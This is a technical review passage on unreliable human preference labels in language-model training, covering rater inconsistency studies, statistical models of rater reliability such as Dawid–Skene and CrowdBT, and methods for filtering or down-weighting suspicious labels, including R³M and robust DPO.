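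### Answers without an opinion

People also answer questions on which they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many survey respondents had no stable opinion to report, because their answers to the same question months apart were close to random. They argue that developers should find out whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others, and they sort responses into four types. The examples come from people who scored the same chatbot answer twice:

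| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A correct explanation of geocaching, scored 89 and 15 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
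| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | An answer that only repeated the user's message, scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

This distinction affects which items to repeat. A rater who changes their mind about two interchangeable greetings may still be careful, since neither greeting is better. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving such exchanges out of preference data or asking only whether the answer is acceptable. They also want raters to have an "unsure" button they can use without penalty. Heavy use of it on an item would suggest that the item or the instructions are unclear.

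The types are harder to apply than the table suggests, because they describe what the rater was thinking. When a rater gives the same text a low score and later a high one, the scores alone don't show whether the rater had no opinion or changed their mind.

### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two existing datasets. For one of them, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with AI models. Up to four models answered a person's opening message, and the person scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number.

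*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a more uniform design, in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. An AI model had written versions of each request at eleven levels, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final selection favored the middle levels.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in both datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%), but neither figure is a clean measure of self-contradiction.

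The search in PRISM matched pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, so different scores may have been justified. An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% in a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. But PRISM routinely shows several answers to one message, so many of those pairs may be competing answers that the rater was supposed to tell apart.

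The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the message, the answer and the model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These 44 cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers had already excluded every pair whose scores differed by less than 15 points. Some of the 44 may also not be changes over time, because PRISM's later turns show two answers from one model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice.

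The link between content and type, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that the categories are meaningful, is also partly built into the classification. One criterion for assigning the type was whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, and all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk were labelled non-attitudes.

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in a way that should change the rating, such as asking for a student's personal details rather than just grades. According to the appendix, about 106 of the 392 ratings of those four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. The researchers counted these as inconsistent in the 35.7% but as consistent in their later analysis. Counting them as consistent lowers the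 rate to about 20%.

The three equivalent pairs are the better test. People's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding security flaws in software, and 24% for two about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor, which one person scored 100 and 0.

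Some of the gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts. One reactor prompt asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other asks about maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. The first sounds more like sabotage, and the raters as a group scored it 15 points higher. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would help. The result is still good evidence that wording can change harm ratings a great deal, but three pairs are too few to show how common this is.

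### Whether the stricter raters are really more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency biases the combined result. They base this on the PluriHarms raters, whose more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

This analysis measures inconsistency without using repeats or reworded prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the rater–theme combinations with at least five prompts. For each one they calculated

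inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

The ratio is near 0 when a rater scores everything in a theme alike, and near 1 when the scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. The researchers read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Raters who score near the top of the scale may look consistent only because their scores have little room to vary. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of m can't have a variance above m × (100 − m), which is 2,500 for an average of 50 but only 900 for an average of 90. Dividing by the rater's own typical variance removes only part of this problem when the ceiling affects some themes more than others.

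Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts on a dangerous theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A stricter rater scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. On the dangerous theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.38 and the strict rater's is 0.17, because three of the strict rater's scores are at the maximum. On the mild theme, the ratios are 0.38 and 0.53. The two raters therefore look about equally consistent when the ratios are averaged over both themes. The ceiling could explain the correlation only if the themes in the analysis consist mostly of prompts that strict raters score near 100. The appendices include no check for this, such as repeating the analysis without scores close to 100.

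A more serious problem is that the ratio penalizes raters for noticing how harmful each prompt is. PluriHarms deliberately varies the level of harm, and Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the intended levels and people's ratings. If every theme contains a similar mix of mild and severe prompts, someone who scores purely by severity will have a ratio of about 1 and seem to have no stable view. Someone who scores every self-harm prompt 100 and every privacy prompt 20, regardless of what the prompts ask for, will have a ratio of 0. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who react to the topic and people who weigh the details. A better test would compare the harm scores of raters who did and didn't contradict themselves on the three equivalent pairs.

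The claim that filtering changes 18.6% of majority verdicts is also questionable, because the figure may combine two separate comparisons. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score passed 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%. PluriHarms also has many borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily when only five people vote. Judging the effect of consistency would therefore require knowing how many verdicts change after removing a random half of the raters.

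Screening raters by background would not solve the problem of inconsistency, because age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. The ratios also varied smoothly across raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so any cutoff would be arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on filtered labels, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better one.

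## Estimating each rater's reliability from agreement with other raters

Comparing raters with one another can catch people whom the consistency checks miss, such as someone who always picks the longer answer. It can also estimate each person's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three people judge the same items. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of them, and each agrees with rater 3 on 74%. If every item has one right answer, the three make their mistakes independently, and all of them do better than chance, then raters 1 and 2 are each right 90% of the time and rater 3 is right 80% of the time.

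### From agreement rates to accuracies

Two raters agree on a two-way choice when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

The algebra is simpler with each rater's edge over a coin flip, e = 2a − 1. A coin flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater has an edge of 1. Substituting gives

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

An agreement rate of 82% therefore means that e₁ × e₂ = 0.64, and a rate of 74% means that e₁ × e₃ and e₂ × e₃ are both 0.48. To isolate rater 1, multiply the two products that contain e₁ and divide by the one that doesn't:

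e₁² = (0.64 × 0.48) / 0.48 = 0.64

So e₁ is 0.8, and rater 1's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. The same steps give 90% for rater 2. For rater 3, e₃² = (0.48 × 0.48) / 0.64 = 0.36, so e₃ is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80%. The negative square roots fit the data just as well, so we have to assume that raters are more accurate than chance.

A simpler method is to treat the majority as right and count how often each rater agrees with it. In the example, this gives 91% for raters 1 and 2, and 83% for rater 3. All three figures are too high, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. In *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) compared this method with the three-way formula on simulated raters who were wrong 20% or 30% of the time. With three raters and 400 items, the three-way formula missed the true error rate by 3.5 percentage points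 on average, and the majority method missed it by 6.3. With five raters and 200 items, the majority method did slightly better, at 3.4 points against 3.6.

To evaluate one rater in a larger group, Joglekar and colleagues split the others into two teams, take each team's majority choice, and apply the formula to the rater and the two teams. But a team can be less reliable than its best member. If one member is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the team's majority is right only 79% of the time. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) instead compares each rater with the most informative pair of other raters.

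Sampling error is modest for good raters. With 100 shared items, the accuracies in the example have standard errors of four to five points, compared with three to four if the developer had an answer key. Weak raters are much harder to measure. If all three raters were right 60% of the time, the developer would need about 1,800 shared items to reduce the standard error to five points, compared with about 100 with an answer key. This is because the formula divides by the product of two edges, and when that product is close to zero, a small error in the measured agreement changes the result greatly. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) gives an upper bound on the error that is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the smallest edge, so halving that edge makes the bound 32 times as large.

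### Why an agreement score doesn't identify the bad rater

Many projects report a single figure for agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the other. For example, if two raters each flag five of 100 answers as harmful but never flag the same one, they agree on 90 of the 100, yet their alpha is slightly below zero.

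Alpha pools all the raters, so a low score doesn't show who is responsible. The three raters in the example disagree on an average of 23.3% of choices. Chance would produce 50% disagreement if the software shuffles the sides, so alpha is about 0.53. Three raters who each chose correctly 86.5% of the time would get the same alpha. Replacing rater 3 would help the first group, but the second group has no weak member to replace.

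Comparing the raters pair by pair shows that both low agreement rates involve rater 3. Two raters form only one pair, so this comparison isn't possible with them. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 98% and 75%.

A low alpha does not prove that any rater is careless, because careful raters who split 70–30 on every item have an alpha of only 0.16.

### The Dawid–Skene model

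The three-way formula gives each rater a single accuracy for all items, but some raters make one kind of mistake more than another. A rater who favors the left-hand answer is usually right when the left one is better and often wrong when the right one is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a model to handle this problem in medical records, where the patient's true state may never be known. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists examining teeth.

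In the model, every item belongs to one hidden class. For comparisons, the classes can be L (the left-hand answer is better) and R (the right-hand answer is better). A share π(k) of the items belongs to class k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, in which θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the rater reports l when the true class is k. The matrix contains two unknown numbers per rater when there are two classes, but 20 for a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", so the five-point scale requires far more labels from each rater.

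If yᵢⱼ is rater j's label on item i, the probability of all the labels on that item is

sum over k of [ π(k) × product over j of θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ]

The documentation for Stan, a language for statistical models, notes that the product includes only the labels that exist. Raters therefore don't all have to judge the same items.

Knowing the right answers would make it easy to calculate the confusion matrices, and knowing the matrices would make it easy to infer the answers. Expectation–maximization (EM) alternates between the two:

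- **E-step.** For each item, calculate Tᵢ(k), the chance that its true class is k, by dividing class k's term in the sum above by the whole sum.
- **M-step.** Set π(k) to the average of Tᵢ(k). Set θⱼ(k, l) to the total of Tᵢ(k) over the items that rater j labeled l, divided by the total over all items that rater j labeled.

The table below shows one round for four raters and five items. Rater 4 always clicks left. The starting chance of R is the share of raters who chose it.

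| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Chance of R at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | L | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | L | L | L | L | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | R | R | R | L | 75% | 96% |
| 4 | R | R | R | L | 75% | 96% |
| 5 | R | R | L | L | 50% | 64% |

The starting chances of R add up to 2 expected R items (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5), which leaves 3 expected L items, so the M-step sets π(R) to 0.4 and π(L) to 0.6. Rater 1 chose R on items 3, 4 and 5, which contain both expected R items, and L on items 1 and 2, which contain two of the three expected L items. Rater 1's estimated accuracy is therefore 100% on R and 67% on L. Rater 2 gave the same labels, so its estimates are the same. Rater 3 gets 75% on R and 83% on L, and rater 4 gets 0% on R and 100% on L.

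The E-step can now reconsider item 5, on which the raters split two against two:

- If L is better: 0.6 × 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.83 × 1 = 0.056
- If R is better: 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.100

The chance of R is therefore 0.100 / 0.156 = 64%. Rater 4 would have clicked left either way, so their label multiplies both lines by 1 and has no effect. A second round raises the chance of R to 90%.

Five items are far too few in practice. Rater 1's 100% accuracy on R is estimated from only two expected items, yet it sets the probability that this rater picks L when R is better to exactly zero, and later rounds cannot change that. Adding a small constant to every count prevents zero probabilities.

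Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting values. But it can stop at a solution that fits better than nearby ones without being the best overall, so the starting values matter. In Joglekar and colleagues' simulations, EM and the three-way formula were about equally accurate, but EM gave no confidence intervals.

### Models for comparisons

Dawid–Skene treats each pair as a separate question with its own hidden answer. This wastes information when the same items appear in many pairs, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A is probably better than C. Ranking 100 chatbots would involve 4,950 separate questions, and the model would not account for some pairs being closer than others. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) raise the same objection to treating pairs separately in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*.

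CrowdBT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, adds rater reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. Rater k reports the true preference with probability η and the reverse with probability 1 − η. Writing σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, the model is

P(rater k prefers A to B) = η × σ(a − b) + (1 − η) × σ(b − a)

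If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If η is 0.5, the probability is 50% whatever the scores, so the rater's labels have no influence. If η is 0, the rater always reports the opposite, and the model can use those labels by reversing them.

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues alternate between finding the best scores with the reliabilities held fixed and finding the best reliabilities with the scores held fixed. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every other item, because otherwise an item that won all its comparisons would have no finite best score.

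An alternative model multiplies the score gap by a reliability β:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(β × (a − b))

A β of 1 describes the ideal rater, 0 a random one, and −1 someone who reverses the preference. An earlier version appears in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019). The two models make different assumptions about how people go wrong, as the chance of picking the better answer shows:

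| Score gap | Ideal rater | CrowdBT with η = 0.8 | β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 97% |

CrowdBT suits a rater who sometimes answers without reading and so gets even obvious items wrong. The β model suits a careful rater who can't see small differences but rarely misses a large one, so under this model a single misclick on an obvious item is strong evidence of unreliability.

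The β model also has no natural scale. Doubling every score gap and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore use β to compare raters' reliability, but not to tell whether the crowd as a whole is careful.

Neither model recognizes position bias. FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, adds it explicitly:

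P(rater k prefers A to B) = c × σ(a − b) + (1 − c) × σ(r × x)

Here c is the share of choices that the rater bases on the content, x is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and r measures how strongly the rater leans left. If a rater reads 70% of the items and always clicks left on the rest, they must have read any item where they chose the right-hand answer, so that label deserves full weight and a click on the left deserves less. CrowdBT doesn't make this distinction, and as Bugakova and colleagues point out, it treats raters with such a bias as if they answered at random.

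Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on comparisons of reading passages by adding simulated raters who always chose the first passage. FactorBT's accuracy held steady even when there were as many simulated raters as real ones, while the other methods lost accuracy. In a test on search results with two kinds of fake raters, some favoring the left side and others favoring the search engine Yandex, CrowdBT was steadier than FactorBT, although CrowdBT models neither bias. FactorBT also requires the developer to list the suspected biases in advance.

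### A recent algorithm and its guarantees

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed a faster way to fit the β model. Their EM algorithm replaces the logistic curve with a temporary quadratic approximation, which makes the next calculations exact. For each comparison, let d be the current score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let z = β × d. The algorithm first calculates

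κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), or 1/4 if z is 0

It then updates each rater's reliability from all of that rater's comparisons:

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

Finally, the algorithm solves a set of linear equations for the scores, in which raters with a β near 0 have almost no influence and those with a negative β count in reverse. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving.

Suppose a rater has judged four pairs, each with a score gap of 1, and picked the higher-scoring answer in three. The sum of d is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. If β starts at 0.8, κ is 0.237 and the updated β is 1.05. In practice, Shejole and colleagues add 1 to the sum of κd² to pull β toward 0, so the same four labels give only 0.51. Forty labels with the same success rate give 0.95. A rater with few labels therefore has little influence at first, however good those labels are.

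The researchers prove that each refitting step ends close to the best solution for that step, but only under conditions that real data don't meet. All true scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so an ideal rater has at most a 55% chance of picking the better answer. No rater's comparisons may form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, so each rater must make fewer comparisons than there are items to rank. The total number of comparisons is therefore less than the number of raters times the number of items. But at the precision the theorem requires, the proof needs more than a million times that many comparisons. No dataset can meet both the loop and the size requirements, so the support for the algorithm comes from the experiments.

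### How much the models help

Shejole and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets with an outside answer key. In one, raters decided which of two photographed people was older, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking against real ages. In the other, raters decided which of two passages was harder to read, and the key was a standard reading level. The figures show how often the fitted scores put two photos or passages in the right order:

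| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| β model, new algorithm | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face data, which contain 250,249 comparisons by 4,091 raters, modeling reliability added 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed golden questions with large age gaps, so few bad raters remained. The new algorithm's main advantage there was speed. It took about seven seconds, while an older method of fitting the β model took 83 seconds and reached 79.20%.

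The gain was larger on the reading passages, where CrowdBT beat plain Bradley–Terry by two points across 11,763 comparisons from 624 raters. Chen and colleagues had found a similar gain of 1.6 points on a slightly larger version of the data. It is less clear which rater-aware model is best. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) also used the reading data and measured rank correlation with the key, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their versions of the β model scored 0.37 to 0.38, CrowdBT 0.35, and plain Bradley–Terry 0.34.

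Shejole and colleagues then added fake raters to the face data until 44.4% of the pool was fake. The fake raters clicked at random in one test, always chose the same side in another, and reversed the right answer in a third. A fourth test mixed all three types. The β models lost the least accuracy, followed by CrowdBT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much more.

Reversed labels are especially damaging to a method that ignores who gave them. If 44.4% of raters reverse every choice and the rest are honest, the better answer's lead shrinks to 11% of its original size, and detecting it takes about 81 times as many labels. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, prove a similar rule for finding the best few of many candidates. If a known share h of the comparisons comes from honest raters, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/(2h − 1)². Their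 guarantee is considerably weaker when h is unknown.

Tracking individual raters mostly avoids this problem. The raters in the face dataset and the fake raters each made about 61 comparisons, which is plenty to recognize someone who contradicts the consensus nearly every time. The model can then reverse that person's labels. But the fake raters were easy to detect because each followed one fixed rule. A rater who is careful in the morning and careless in the afternoon would be harder to detect.

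### When the estimates fail

Estimating reliability is worthwhile when raters differ widely and each has labelled dozens of items that other people also labelled. Joglekar and colleagues calculate the benefit when nine raters vote on one item and three of them are wrong 10% of the time and six 30%. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of (1 − error rate) / error rate cuts the chance of a wrong result from about 2% to 1%. In language-model training, most answers appear in only one pair, so the comparison models also need a reward model to supply the scores.

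With few labels per rater, estimating each rater's reliability can make the results worse. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 raters with reliabilities between 0 and 1, so none reversed their preferences. When the whole crowd supplied only a few thousand comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the 100 candidates better than CrowdBT or the β model did. Bradley–Terry did poorly in their main simulation because reliabilities there were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so half the raters were reversing their choices. Xie and colleagues prove that modeling real differences in reliability gives more precise scores when the model is correct and the data are plentiful, but their theorem doesn't establish how many labels are enough.

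A developer should also check how uncertain a rater's estimated error rate is before dismissing them. A rater whose estimated error rate is 30%, plus or minus ten points, may really be wrong only 20% of the time. Joglekar and colleagues suggest removing a rater only if the lower end of the range is above the highest acceptable error rate. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) describes how to calculate narrower ranges from the same labels.

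Poor starting values can turn the whole ranking upside down. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters of varying quality and fitted CrowdBT twice, once by assuming at the start that everyone was perfect and once by using each rater's score on five golden questions. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly:

| Average chance that a rater reports the truth | Plain Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT, everyone perfect at the start | CrowdBT, five golden questions |
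|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the last row, most raters were wrong most of the time. Starting with every rater treated as perfect, CrowdBT returned the reversed ranking, which fits the labels as well as the true one does. Shejole and colleagues write that CrowdBT needs golden questions to get started, but these results show that it needs them only when bad raters may outnumber good ones.

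The most serious problem is correlated errors, and the mildest form arises because some items are harder than others. Suppose three raters are always right on the easy half of the items and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, but they agree so often on the easy items that the three-way formula estimates their accuracy at 86%. Joglekar and colleagues found this kind of correlation in all three of their real datasets. Their confidence intervals still contained the measured error rates about as often as they should have, although in one dataset the answer key was the majority's opinion. In another dataset, estimating error rates separately for easy and hard items improved the intervals.

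Shared bias distorts the estimates much more. Suppose raters 1 and 2 both judge by length, which picks the better answer 75% of the time, while rater 3 reads carefully and is right 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and each agrees with rater 3 on 70% of the items. The three-way formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for raters 1 and 2 and 70% for rater 3. More labels from the same three people would only make the developer more confident in these wrong estimates. The formula can also underrate a careful rater with minority tastes.

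## Filtering and down-weighting individual labels

The methods for estimating rater reliability need rater identifiers and items that several people have judged. Datasets such as HH-RLHF have neither, so a label can only be compared with the prediction of a model trained on similar items. If the model strongly favors the answer the rater rejected, the label looks suspicious.

A developer can delete a suspicious label, flip it, soften it or give it less weight. Suppose a model gives the recorded choice a probability of 5% (a score gap of about −3). In ordinary training, the label pulls the scores toward the recorded choice with a strength of one minus that probability, or 0.95. Deleting the label reduces the pull to zero. Flipping it creates a pull of only 0.05 in the other direction, because the model already gives the other choice a probability of 95%. Softening the label so that the recorded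 choice is better with a probability of 90%, rather than with certainty, lowers the pull to 0.85. Halving the label's weight lowers it to about 0.48.

The right treatment depends on why the label looks wrong. If the rater misclicked, flipping the label recovers what they meant. If both answers are equally bad, flipping only replaces one arbitrary label with another, so deletion is better. If the rater was right and the model is wrong, all four treatments lose information, and flipping does the most damage.

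### A correction term for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R³M, adds a separate correction δ for each label to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(recorded choice) = σ(d + δ)

Here d is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A large δ attributes the label to an error, so the scores don't have to change to fit it. Without a limit, corrections could explain every label and the model would learn nothing. The training objective therefore includes a penalty of λ × |δ|, which keeps most corrections at zero. For a given score gap, the best correction is

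δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0)

With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero. A label to which the model gives a probability of at least 50% gets no correction. A label with a gap of −3 gets a correction of 3, which raises its probability to 50% and lowers its pull from 0.95 to 0.5. In general, the formula caps every label's pull at λ and corrects any label to which the model gives a probability below 1 − λ. A smaller λ therefore gives more protection against wrong labels but weakens more of the correct ones.

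The idea of giving each comparison its own penalized correction comes from crowdsourced ranking. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) takes this approach and shows that it amounts to looking for circular preferences. No ranking fits every label in a circle, so at least one label needs a correction. The method looks for a small set of corrections that accounts for most of the circles.

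Xu, Xiong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated comparisons among 16 items. They reversed some of the labels and measured how often a reversed label looked more suspicious than a correct one. This happened 99.9% of the time with 5% of labels reversed, 98% with 30%, 90% with 40%, and 50% with half reversed, which is no better than guessing. With 5,000 comparisons, the rate with 40% reversed rose from 90% to 98%.

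Sixteen items form only 120 pairs, so 1,000 comparisons cover each pair about eight times. Language-model preference data are much less favorable because most answers appear in only one pair, which leaves no circular preferences to find. R³M instead has to rely on the reward model to detect similarities between different items.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned scores is at most a constant times

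4s/n + C × m/n

where n is the number of labels, s the number of wrong ones, m the number of possible prompt–answer combinations, and C another constant. More data shrink the second term. The first shrinks only if wrong labels become a smaller share of the data, for example 100 in 10,000 and then 1,000 in a million. Raters who err on 10% of items would instead produce 1,000 and then 100,000 wrong labels, and the bound would never approach zero.

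The theorem also doesn't show that the corrections help, so the case for R³M depends on experiments. The theorem sets the penalty at a level equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which caps each label's pull at 1. A label's pull is always below 1 anyway, so every correction is zero and R³M becomes ordinary training.

In the language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on human preferences for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training:

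| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Train, delete pairs with a low score gap, train again | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R³M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On summaries, R³M and simple deletion are therefore tied, though deletion takes twice as much computation. R³M corrected 10.8% of the summary labels but only 1.2% of the dialogue labels, which came from HH-RLHF. Cleanlab had flagged 39% of the labels in that dataset. Correcting one label in 80 seems unlikely to raise the win rate by four points, so some of the dialogue gain may be luck. R³M did find questionable labels, since Claude 3 agreed less often with the corrected labels than with the rest.

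### Filtering with reward models and AI judges

Filtering methods score how suspicious each label is, then delete or flip the most suspicious ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes training ten reward models on the same preferences in different orders. For each pair, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is averaged across the ten models. A negative average suggests that the label is wrong, and an average near zero suggests that the two answers are about equally good. A developer can also use reward models trained elsewhere or ask a chatbot to score both answers.

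Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Eight of the methods delete or flip labels on the basis of one of four tests:

- GPT-4o gives the rejected answer a higher score.
- The average score gap from eight reward models trained on the same dataset is among the lowest.
- More than half of six public reward models prefer the rejected answer.
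- All six of them prefer it.

The other five methods use rules of thumb. Two select prompts for complexity or variety without looking at the labels, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answers.

Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset, trained Llama 3 8B on it with DPO, and scored the new model's answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. Higher scores are better:

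| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the dataset, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
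| Reward models trained on the dataset, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deleting the labels that most of the six reward models rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. With five other base models, deletion always raised the score on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but did so in only five of ten cases on the other two datasets. Reward models both cleaned the data and scored the results, so the gains may partly reflect biases that reward models share.

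Deleting flagged items usually worked better than flipping their labels. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 items that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged items had poor prompts, such as a plain greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Deletion removes the poor prompts, while flipping keeps them and makes some correct labels wrong.

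A second measure gave different winners. GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on the cleaned and original data for 200 prompts, and Yeh and Li counted how often the cleaned version won or tied. Keeping the most complex prompts scored highest on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 76% and 78%, compared with 70.5% and 77% for the majority vote. So a method that doesn't use the labels did about as well as the best label filter, although it was less reliable with other base models. Because ties count as successes, these percentages are higher than ordinary win rates would be.

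On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting only the labels that all six reward models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting the larger set that most of them rejected raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain if deleting labels helps by removing mistakes, because the unanimous cases should include the clearest mistakes. Training results may vary a lot from run to run, in which case small differences in the table mean little. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without true labels they can't measure how many bad labels a method misses or how many good ones it removes.

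### Robust DPO

Filters either keep or discard each label. *PORT* (2026) points out that this can discard a whole pair when only part of an answer misleads the model. Other methods keep every label but change how much each one affects training.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), doesn't try to find the wrong labels. It assumes that each label had the same known chance ε of being flipped, and it corrects for the average effect. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that this adds a constant to every label's pull:

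pull = (1 − p) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

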